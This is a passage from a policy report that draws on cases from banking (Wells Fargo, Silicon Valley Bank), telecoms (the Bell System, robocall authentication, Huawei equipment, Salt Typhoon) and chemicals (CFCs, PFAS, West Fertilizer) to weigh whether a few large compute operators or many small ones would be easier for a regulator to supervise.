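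The Federal Reserve found a penalty it could impose on a huge bank without endangering it. Employees of Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and risk controls. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

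Under the Fed's asset cap, Wells Fargo's customers could keep using their accounts, and the bank could make new loans as old ones came due. But the bank fell further behind each year as competitors expanded. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by almost 60% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's stayed roughly the same. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the cap an "unprecedented punishment."

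The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted its cap on Wells Fargo's growth on 3 June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had checked the bank's repairs. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision," according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026. That left the bank with no public enforcement orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

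The cap clearly hurt Wells Fargo, but it took more than seven years to produce the changes the Fed wanted. In the meantime, as House Financial Services Committee Democrats pointed out in a letter to the Fed, other agencies kept finding violations, including a failure to act in investment clients' best interest that cost the bank $35 million. The Fed also had to make an exception in 2020 so that the bank could offer emergency pandemic loans to small businesses.

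American regulators have since capped the assets of another large bank. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of one of Canada's six big banks, pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and paid about $3 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency imposed the cap on TD's American retail banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, enough to cause a crisis when it failed, yet it avoided the strictest rules. In 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold for those rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply them to banks above $100 billion. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015.

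Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Two days later, the government guaranteed all the deposits because it judged that the failure threatened the financial system.

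The threshold was only part of the problem. A review that Barr led for the Fed found that supervisors had identified many weaknesses but were slow to make the bank fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the Fed had moved it from its team for regional banks to its team for large banks. The new team didn't issue its first ratings until August 2022. Barr also blamed lighter rules and a shift in the Fed's culture after 2018, when supervisors came under pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

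### From banks to data centres

Banks can fail within days because they owe depositors money on demand but have lent much of it out for years at a time. One failure can frighten depositors at other banks. A compute operator has no depositors, and if it goes bankrupt, its chips still work and another company can buy them. Its lenders may lose money, but the loss doesn't make other operators' data centres less secure.

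Evidence about banking crises is therefore a poor guide to compute. The benefit that Beck and colleagues tentatively attributed to diversification has no obvious equivalent in compute, because serving many kinds of customers doesn't make an operator less likely to overlook a dangerous one. Nationwide branches protected Canada's banks from local recessions, but spreading data centres across ten provinces wouldn't protect anyone from an operator that failed to check its customers.

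The cases about rules and penalties apply better to compute operators. HSBC neglected its checks even though it could easily afford them. Prosecutors feared that convicting it would cause a financial panic, but they would have less to fear from convicting a cloud company. Its customers couldn't all leave in a day, and its services could continue as long as the government didn't cut off its power or ban it from public contracts.

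A growth cap would work much faster on a compute operator than it did on Wells Fargo. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, an operator with a quarter of the total would have less than 8% after a one-year freeze. The regulator would have to count rented chips as well as owned ones, or the operator could keep growing by renting from neoclouds.

Many small compute operators would probably be harder to supervise than many small banks. Banks need a licence before they can take deposits, so European regulators have a complete list of them, including the smallest. Companies don't need a licence to start running AI chips, which is partly why the US Commerce Department couldn't say how many small cloud companies its proposed customer checks would affect.

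Size thresholds also need to be updated faster for compute operators than for banks. The ECB based its 2025 annual assessment on banks' assets at the end of 2024, and any changes in status would have taken effect on 1 January 2026. That one-year delay is tolerable for most banks, but a compute operator that grew as fast as its market would be more than three times as large by the time its new supervisor took over.

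## Telecoms: national carriers against small providers

Phone companies, like compute operators, run expensive equipment that customers can use to harm strangers. In the United States, three national mobile carriers serve most people, while thousands of small providers carry calls over the internet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates both, so we can use its record to compare large firms with small ones.

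### The Bell System

Before 1984, the FCC mainly had to watch one company. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran about 80% of the country's telephones, carried nearly all long-distance calls and made most of their own equipment. AT&T fully owned 22 of its 24 local companies, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

The FCC suspected AT&T of overcharging ordinary callers, who had no alternative, and using the money to undercut rivals in private lines, the dedicated connections that businesses rented. The agency began investigating all of AT&T's rates in 1965, as Judge Howard Markey recounted in a later appeals court opinion. An early cost study suggested that AT&T earned about 10% on long-distance calls and almost nothing on its cheapest bulk private lines.

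To prove a cross-subsidy, the FCC had to know what private lines cost, but private lines shared cables and buildings with ordinary calls. Suppose a cable costs $100 million a year and private lines use 40% of it. If each service pays for the capacity it uses, private lines cost $40 million. But if a cable for ordinary calls alone would have cost AT&T $90 million a year, private lines added only $10 million. If private lines bring in $25 million, they receive a $15 million subsidy under the first method and make a $15 million profit under the second.

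AT&T preferred methods like the second. The FCC took until 1976 to choose one closer to the first, and then found that AT&T's accounts weren't detailed enough for it to apply the method reliably. AT&T also openly defended some cross-subsidies, arguing that it needed profitable services to support unprofitable ones.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, partly over cross-subsidies and partly over its treatment of competitors that needed to connect to its local networks. AT&T argued that the FCC already regulated it. But in his 1982 opinion on the settlement, Judge Harold Greene noted that two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T had testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company. Greene found that the Bell companies had both the ability and the incentive to shut out competitors, according to *Supplemented Statement of Mark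 Rosenblum*.

AT&T agreed to break itself up, and on 1 January 1984 seven regional companies took over its local networks, while it kept long distance and manufacturing. Its chairman, Charles Brown, later called the breakup the "least worst" of his alternatives (Baxter, Brown and colleagues, in *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*). The regional companies had no long-distance business to subsidise, so regulators no longer had to trace money between local and long-distance service. Regulators still had plenty of other work, such as setting the prices that long-distance companies paid to use local networks.

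A compute regulator's task would be easier in one respect, because it can count chips without deciding how to divide their cost. But it could face a similar problem if a rule treated Google's use of its own chips differently from its customers' use of them, since the same data centres serve both.

### How phone companies authenticate a call

Robocallers often fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen, a practice known as spoofing. A 2019 law, the TRACED Act, told the FCC to require a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which lets phone companies check where a number came from. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how it works:

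1. A phone company gets a token from the system's administrator and shows it to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues a digital certificate confirming the company's identity. Certificates expire, so the company must keep renewing them.
2. When a customer makes a call, the company creates a record containing the caller's number, the company's name and a grade, and signs it digitally. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it can vouch for neither.
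3. The signed record travels with the call through any companies in between.
4. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to check the signature, and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

A valid signature identifies the company that vouched for a call, but the caller may still be a fraudster. The grade is also only as reliable as the company that assigns it. TNS (2026), a company that analyses call traffic, found that up to 13% of traffic from invalid numbers carried an A grade in 2025.

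### More time for small providers

Large phone companies had to adopt the system by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave providers with 100,000 or fewer lines until 30 June 2023 because the fixed cost would be a greater burden for them. In December 2021 it shortened the extension by a year for some of these providers because it found that they originated "a large and disproportionate amount of robocalls" (*Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, Federal Register, 2022).

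Of the 19 companies that another agency had warned about robocalls in January 2020, the FCC believed that only one had more than 100,000 lines. It also cited TNS estimates that the six largest carriers' share of high-risk calls fell from 11% in 2019 to 6% in 2020 and 4% in the first half of 2021. TNS argued that robocalls were moving to small networks as large carriers adopted authentication, and that the extension for small providers had probably made this shift worse. But the share fell before the June 2021 deadline, so the extension can't explain all of the decline.

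Whether a company had its own lines was a better guide to the offenders than its size. Investigators seldom traced robocalls to a company with its own lines, whether large or small. A rural phone company, for example, knows its customers and can easily disconnect a suspicious one. Most of the robocalls came from small companies that sold internet calling over other companies' connections, and some of these sellers specialised in the services that robocallers use.

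The FCC therefore moved the deadline for small providers without their own lines to 30 June 2022 and kept the 2023 deadline for the others. Any small provider that it suspected of originating illegal calls would have 90 days to adopt the system if it failed to stop the calls or answer the FCC's questions.

The order also contains evidence that the riskier companies could comply. Of the 328 companies that sold only internet calling, without the internet connection itself, 32% had fully adopted authentication, compared with 12% of the 1,440 others. Authentication signatures work only on internet-based networks, so companies with old telephone switches had more to replace.

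Old equipment is still a problem. TNS reports that 85% of traffic between the top carriers carried signatures in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. Smalley's news report on similar figures, *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules*, describes most smaller carriers as failing to comply with the law. That probably overstates the violations, because the FCC still exempts some networks that can't carry the signatures.

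### Eleven thousand registrations

Companies that carry calls to American phones must also register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and explain how they keep illegal calls off their networks. The database had more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). More than 1,900 companies were taking part in caller-ID authentication, according to STI-GA (2026), which governs the system.

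The FCC removed more than 1,400 filings between January 2025 and July 2026, including 1,388 through two orders in August 2025. The companies named in those orders had left out required information, which doesn't prove that they carried illegal calls. Later removals came in small batches. The FCC cut off 14 companies on 2 September (FCC, 2026). It cut off eight more on 13 November for ignoring requests to help trace suspected robocalls (Keith, 2026).

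Removal effectively shuts a company out of the American phone network, because other phone companies then have two days to stop accepting its calls, apart from emergency calls. The FCC can remove a small provider without disrupting many people's service, but it could hardly remove a carrier as large as Verizon.

But the people behind a small provider can start another one. The FCC found that One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies it had already ordered to stop carrying illegal calls. The FCC also suspects that some people register spare companies in advance so they can resume calling as soon as it removes the first. It is considering whether to require a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. That would make fines easier to collect from companies with few assets, and the bank's checks might keep some fraudsters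 out.

### Huawei equipment in rural networks

Small carriers also bought most of the Chinese network equipment that the US government later ordered removed. The Verge reported that equipment from Huawei and ZTE was cheap, and a rural carrier has few customers to share the cost of each tower.

The largest carriers mostly avoided Huawei and ZTE, partly because officials could pressure each carrier individually. In 2010, Commerce Secretary Gary Locke called Sprint's chief executive about the security of a planned network upgrade, and Sprint rejected bids from both suppliers. When the Japanese company SoftBank sought approval to buy Sprint in 2013, it agreed to remove Huawei equipment from the network of Clearwire, which Sprint was taking over. In 2012, a congressional committee had publicly urged all American carriers to avoid both suppliers, but many rural carriers kept using them.

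A 2018 law barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that used Huawei equipment, but the ban took effect only in August 2020, too late to explain the large carriers' choices. Those carriers already had valuable government business, however, and fear of losing it may have influenced them earlier. Many rural carriers depend on federal subsidies, which gave the government a different kind of leverage over them. In November 2019 the FCC voted to stop carriers from spending those subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a security threat.

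Congress then required carriers to remove the equipment they already had and offered to pay for the removal. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion and did not authorise the other $3.08 billion until December 2024. By June 2026, carriers with two million customers or fewer had finished 53 of their 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier (Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026)). Most of the rest had received extensions.

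The programme has also created a lot of work for the FCC and its contractor. By the end of May 2026, they had received 57,743 claims for payment and approved claims worth $1.49 billion. They check invoices against a list of typical prices and ask for more information when something looks wrong. One recipient, Stealth Communications, refused to let inspectors into two of its sites, and the FCC proposed a fine of $14,000.

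A phone call to Sprint cost far less than this programme, but the comparison exaggerates the advantage of large firms, because persuading a company not to buy equipment is always cheaper than paying it to replace a working network. At least one large carrier also had the equipment, since Level 3, part of Lumen, is in the programme. Customer numbers can understate the risk from small carriers, because some of their Huawei equipment was near nuclear missile bases on the Great Plains.

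### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024, news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into several American carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group didn't need Chinese equipment to get into even the largest networks. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports that at least eight American companies were breached and attributes the break-ins to publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. The companies had left known weaknesses open even though they could afford security teams that a rural carrier couldn't.

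Concentration helped the hackers because a few break-ins gave them access to much of the country's traffic. Suppose hackers can break into eight companies. If those eight carry nearly all calls, the hackers can reach nearly everyone. If 500 companies of equal size share the calls, eight break-ins expose only 1.6% of them. Small companies may have weaker defences, but the hackers would need to break into more than 60 times as many to reach the same number of people.

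Splitting up compute operators wouldn't protect an AI model in the same way. A phone company holds only its own customers' calls, but a thief could steal an entire model from any operator that stores a complete copy of its weights. If a developer ran its model at ten operators instead of two, thieves would have more places to steal it from.

In January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to protect their networks against unlawful interception. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login, and that failing to fix known vulnerabilities would also appear to break the law. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed that a wide range of communications companies adopt security plans.

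Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling in February. In October they described what carriers had agreed to do voluntarily, including fixing vulnerabilities faster, reviewing who had access to their systems and searching for intruders. The FCC rescinded the ruling on 20 November and also withdrew the proposal for security plans. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) gives the vote to rescind as 2–1, and Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025) reports that it split along party lines.

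The FCC's new majority argued that the 1994 law covered wiretaps in a limited part of a carrier's network and gave the agency no power over security elsewhere. It also thought cooperation worked better than uniform requirements. Commissioner Anna Gomez disagreed, arguing that the attack had revealed "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix their weaknesses (Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*).

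The majority may have been right about the law, but Congress could have given the FCC clearer authority. A small team at a regulator could check whether eight carriers had changed their passwords, so the number of companies wasn't what stopped the FCC from checking. The FCC required security plans from companies that run undersea cables, but it relied on promises for the carriers' main networks.

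### Results on the four tests

The cases give large firms a clearer advantage on supervisory cost and coverage than on compliance or sanctions.

| Case | Supervisory cost | Coverage | Compliance rate | Sanctions that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | Mixed: one main company to watch, but the FCC couldn't establish its costs | Supports: one company ran about 80% of telephones | Unclear: the FCC couldn't prove cross-subsidy | Against: it took an antitrust case to change the company |
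| Robocalls | Supports: the FCC has more than 11,000 filings to check | Supports: removed providers can return under new names | Partly supports: large carriers sign far more calls, but small carriers with their own lines seldom originate robocalls | Against: the FCC can cut off a small provider in two days |
| Huawei equipment | Supports: replacement in mostly small networks produced 57,743 claims | Little evidence | Mostly supports: large carriers generally avoided the equipment | Mixed: merger approvals gave officials a hold over large carriers, and subsidies gave them one over small carriers |
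| Salt Typhoon | Supports: few carriers to check, though the FCC dropped its ruling | Supports: a few carriers hold most of the traffic | Against: large carriers left known weaknesses open | No evidence: the FCC withdrew the ruling before testing it |

### Resellers of phone service and compute

Of these cases, robocalls are the closest comparison to compute, but mainly for resellers. A company that rents chips from an operator and sublets them resembles a small phone company without its own lines. It needs little money to start, can close and reopen under another name, and stands between the operator and the person using the chips. A neocloud that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips is more like a rural carrier with its own network, because neither can easily disappear.

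The FCC requires phone companies to take reasonable steps to keep other companies from sending them large numbers of illegal calls, and in May 2026 it proposed more specific checks. A compute rule could similarly make an operator check its resellers and cut off any that refused to identify their customers. The regulator could then reach hundreds of resellers through a few operators, as long as the resellers didn't own their chips.

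The FCC showed that small internet-calling companies attract more than their share of dangerous customers, but no regulator has shown this for compute resellers. The telecoms comparison also fits hacking better than frontier training, which needs so many chips that an operator would notice the demand even if a reseller hid the developer's name.

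## Chemicals: large producers against small plants

In the late 1980s, governments began to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Thousands of companies used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols, electronics and foam, but a few large companies made them, so here also governments regulated the many users by controlling the few makers. This worked, but in the 2010s foam factories in China were using one of the banned chemicals, so regulators have had to control its users as well.

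### Rationing the makers instead of 10,000 buyers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in a notice in the Federal Register (1987) that seven American companies made CFCs or halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals. About 10,000 companies bought directly from the producers. The EPA thought that giving production and import rights to the 15 to 20 companies that made or imported the chemicals would be far less burdensome than rationing the buyers.

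The makers of ozone-depleting chemicals released very little themselves. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) puts losses during production at less than 2%, with most of the rest escaping when people used, tested or threw away products. Governments regulated the makers because the users were too scattered to monitor. Proposals to regulate AI developers through compute operators follow the same reasoning.

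DuPont made half of the five main CFCs produced in the United States in 1986, by weight, and Allied-Signal made a quarter. These shares come from the production rights that the eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances* lists for four companies. The HHI calculated from those rights is about 3,500, equivalent to roughly three equal firms. That HHI is three times the rough figure for AI chip ownership, though the chip figure is worldwide rather than for one country. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity in the mid-1970s. That is close to Google's share of AI compute.

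A compute regulator could copy several features of the EPA's plan. Companies had 30 days to report what they had made in 1986, and those that didn't could lose their claim to future production rights, so they had a financial reason to report. The EPA was inclined to require daily records of output, raw materials, and reactor temperatures and pressures. Inspectors could then work out how much a plant should have produced and compare that with what it had reported. If a company failed to keep the records, the EPA could assume its plant had run at full capacity.

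Each kilogram above the limit would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $25,000, so an extra tonne could cost a company $25 million. Inspectors could use a data centre's electricity consumption to check the number of chips its operator reported.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont at first resisted regulation of CFCs. After two chemists linked the chemicals to ozone loss in 1974, the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

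In September 1986, DuPont endorsed international limits. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. By 1991 it was urging the US government to bring the deadline forward.

The company's executives attributed the 1988 decision to the science, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already made the commercial decision in 1986. An American ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978 had left manufacturers with too much capacity, and prices had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but customers wouldn't buy them while cheap CFCs were available. International limits would create a market for the substitutes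 and also bind DuPont's European competitors.

Even the last years of CFC production could be profitable, because limits on supply would raise the price. DuPont manager Michael Parr said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." The EPA estimated that the higher prices would transfer between $2 billion and $5.7 billion to producers and importers by 2000, and Congress later taxed part of the gain.

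DuPont's motives are hard to separate because the evidence of ozone loss became stronger just as substitutes became more attractive. Still, the commercial motive explains why a company that had fought regulation for a decade began asking for it. A compute operator has no obvious equivalent motive to support customer checks, since it can't sell a more expensive product to a customer it has to turn away. The largest operators might therefore oppose these checks, as DuPont opposed regulation in 1975, unless they expected the checks to hurt smaller competitors more.

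Because governments relied on a few large companies, those companies also had influence over the timetable. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so the chemical industry shaped their view of what was feasible. Chemical producers could be wrong about what was feasible. Electronics companies stopped using CFCs to clean circuit boards without waiting for DuPont's replacement, because they found they could use water-based solutions or skip the cleaning.

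### How fast production fell

The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in September 1987, required industrial countries only to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010. Industrial countries had already cut their use by 34% between 1986 and 1990, according to UN figures in India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992).

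The treaty worked partly because production couldn't simply move abroad. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and later to restrict imports of products containing them. This mattered a great deal in the EPA's projections. If the United States alone halved its use, the world would lose about 20% of its ozone by 2075, compared with about 3% if most other countries halved theirs too.

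### The return of CFC-11

Makers of insulating foam used CFC-11 to create the bubbles. By 2010 the treaty had banned production for such uses everywhere, and countries reported almost none. Since the chemical stays in the air for decades, scientists expected its concentration to fall steadily as old foam released the CFC-11 it still held.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast after 2012 as it had before. A simple model of the atmosphere implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. More detailed models suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of this apparent increase.

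But circulation couldn't explain everything. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. In Hawaii, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial chemicals commonly emitted in eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues thought old buildings were unlikely to be releasing so much CFC-11 and concluded that someone was probably making it without reporting it.

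In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source. They used weather models to trace plumes of polluted air, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40–60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

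The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already uncovered widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers in 2018, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. News reports described many of the factories as small, but nobody has published a breakdown of emissions by size of firm.

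The Chinese authorities closed some illegal production sites, and emissions fell quickly. According to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), both eastern China's emissions and global emissions had returned to their earlier levels by 2019.

Atmospheric measurements, not factory inspections, had exposed the problem, and the finding was published about five years after the rise began. With data from the stations in Asia, researchers could locate only about half of the increase, and The Conversation (2019) points to gaps in the monitoring network elsewhere.

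Even so, the illegal emissions were small compared with the cuts the treaty had achieved. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was less than 4% of the 350,000 tonnes the world emitted annually in the late 1980s. But CFC-11 is fairly simple to make, so controlling the established producers couldn't stop new ones from starting. Advanced AI chips are much harder to make, so control of their supply is more durable than control of CFC-11.

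### The explosion in West, Texas

Regulators can also overlook a small company that, unlike the foam makers, operates openly. On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the Chemical Safety Board (2016), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

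The Department of Homeland Security had a programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, to stop terrorists from stealing or blowing up such chemicals. Companies that held more than a set amount had to report it, and the department then decided which sites were risky enough to regulate. West Fertilizer never reported, so the department didn't know the site existed. Yet the company had told a Texas state agency that it could have up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. Federal officials could have found the site by comparing the state's list with their own, which they began to do more systematically after the explosion.

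Registration might not have prevented the disaster, because the programme dealt with security, not fire safety. Federal investigators still disagree about whether someone started the fire deliberately. The department was also struggling to handle the sites it knew about. That same month, the Government Accountability Office estimated that reviewing the security plans waiting for approval could take another seven to nine years.

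West Fertilizer also couldn't pay for the harm it caused. It had $1 million of liability insurance, and the damage came to well over $100 million. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the city fought a four-and-a-half-year legal battle involving two much larger companies that made ammonium nitrate stored at the site.

About 1,300 American facilities store this type of fertiliser, and 83% of them are within a quarter of a mile of a home, according to AIHA (2016), an association of workplace health specialists.

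By 2023 the security programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, chosen from more than 40,000 that had reported their chemicals. Its inspectors made about 160 visits a month, enough to reach each site roughly every 20 months, and found at least one security gap on more than a third of them. Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored it, and the government could offer the sites only voluntary help.

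The main trade association for large chemical companies, which also runs Responsible Care, had lobbied to keep the programme. Big companies had already paid for fences, cameras and background checks, and the rules required their smaller competitors to do the same.

### Twenty years between inspections

Many ordinary factories could make ingredients for chemical weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires member states to declare them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's inspectors have thousands of industrial sites to cover, and they made 241 industrial inspections a year in the late 2010s. The site counts below are approximate.

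| What the site handles | Sites open to inspection | Inspections a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small permitted amounts of the most dangerous agents | 27 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Chemicals that are easy to turn into weapons | 200 | 42 | 5 years |
| Common industrial chemicals with some use in weapons | 400 | 19 | 21 years |
| Other organic chemicals in large amounts | 4,300 | 169 | 25 years |
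| All sites | 4,900 | 241 | 20 years |

A site in the largest group has about a 4% chance of an inspection each year, the same as in the earlier example of 500 compute operators. The treaty also limits routine inspections of the two lower-risk groups to 20 a year in any one country. If a country had 1,000 such sites, inspectors would take at least 50 years to visit them all.

Inspectors partly make up for the long intervals between visits by concentrating on the most dangerous chemicals. No routine visit to a factory has publicly exposed a weapons programme, but visits are so infrequent that we can infer little from this about how many violations there have been. Inspectors also work from lists that governments provide, so they can miss undeclared factories. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the sarin for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway at its own compound. Japan hadn't yet come under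 the treaty's inspections, but the cult would probably not have declared its factory even if it had.

A compute regulator could inspect by risk in the same way, visiting the largest clusters every year and choosing smaller ones at random. It would still need its own records of who had bought chips, because the operators it most wanted to find might not register.

### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

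When there are only a few producers, a regulator can find every factory but still not know what the companies have learned internally. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and fire-fighting foam. For decades, 3M was the leading maker of two of them, PFOS and PFOA, and DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon.

In a 2023 study, Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff examined internal company documents released through lawsuits. By 1970, a DuPont-funded laboratory had found PFOA to be highly toxic when inhaled. In 1981 DuPont had evidence that the chemical could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, and a few years later it detected PFOA in drinking water near its factory in West Virginia. The public learned little about this until around 2000.

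The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to tell the EPA promptly about evidence of a substantial risk. But the agency rarely tested chemicals itself, and it let companies keep selling those already on the market without new safety studies. It therefore depended on companies to report evidence against their own products. DuPont had helped to shape the law. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's chairman told a senior executive to work with Congress and the EPA on drafts.

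The EPA did not accuse DuPont of withholding the evidence until 2004, after Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying, obtained the company's files and sent them to the agency. DuPont settled the next year for $16.5 million. That was less than 2% of its yearly profit from products involving PFOA, according to a 2016 article by Nathaniel Rich in the *New York Times Magazine*.

Having few producers probably made the secret easier to keep, since hardly anyone else had a reason to study the chemicals or had workers to test. It also made the chemicals easier to phase out once the EPA understood the danger, because the agency didn't have to find and persuade thousands of users. In 2006 it asked eight companies to eliminate PFOA and related chemicals by 2015, and all eight reported doing so.

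A compute regulator could likewise depend on an operator's own records to learn that a customer had given a false name or that thieves had copied a model.

### Which parts of computing resemble CFC production

Compute has features of both bulk CFC production and foam making.

| Feature of compute | Closer comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | CFC production | It needs large sites that few companies can afford and a regulator can list |
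| Supply of new chips | CFC production | A few companies make them, and newcomers would find them much harder to copy than CFC-11 |
| Running a finished model | Foam making | A few racks of chips can be enough, and they fit in an ordinary building |
| Renting small amounts of compute | Foam making | Customers are numerous, and many choose the cheapest supplier |
| Chips already sold | Foam making | They keep working after the maker stops supplying new ones |

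Old stock matters less for compute than it did for CFCs. In 2008, foam and other products still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, equal to about 26 years of emissions at the 2008 rate. Chips less than a year old make up about 70% of AI compute, so a regulator that controlled new sales would soon cover most of it, as long as the stock kept growing that fast.

Outside measurements would help compute regulators less than they help chemical regulators. Any large release of CFC-11 eventually shows up in air samples, even if nobody knows which factory it came from. A large data centre can be detected from its power supply and heat, but those look much the same whether the chips are training a dangerous model or ranking advertisements.

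Activities can also move from large operators to small ones. If developers learn to train a given model with a tenth of the chips, a job that once needed a hyperscaler's data centre could fit in a single building run by a neocloud. A regulator that oversaw only the largest operators would then have to lower its size threshold and oversee more companies, or accept that it no longer covered models of that kind.

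## What would happen if frontier compute were split among many operators

Work could move from hyperscalers to smaller operators if models needed fewer chips, but chip ownership could also spread because more companies want to enter the business. New companies could each build large data centres, or many small sites could rent out their chips through one platform. Separate owners could also pool their machines for a single training run, using software to coordinate them over the internet. A regulator would have different people to inspect, order or fine in each case.

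Once a regulator knows who holds the chips, the difficulty of supervision depends on the number and size of the operators, and the type of chip makes little difference. A thousand companies running Google's chips would be as hard to supervise as a thousand running Nvidia's. Chip design does affect who owns the hardware, because Nvidia sells to almost anyone while Google has kept most of its own chips.

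### More companies with large data centres

Neoclouds are growing fast from a small base. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts their revenue at $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times that of a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Revenue at Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, rose 571% to $981 million, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). The two companies' combined revenue equalled about 3% of the $168 billion that Haranas reports for worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure that quarter.

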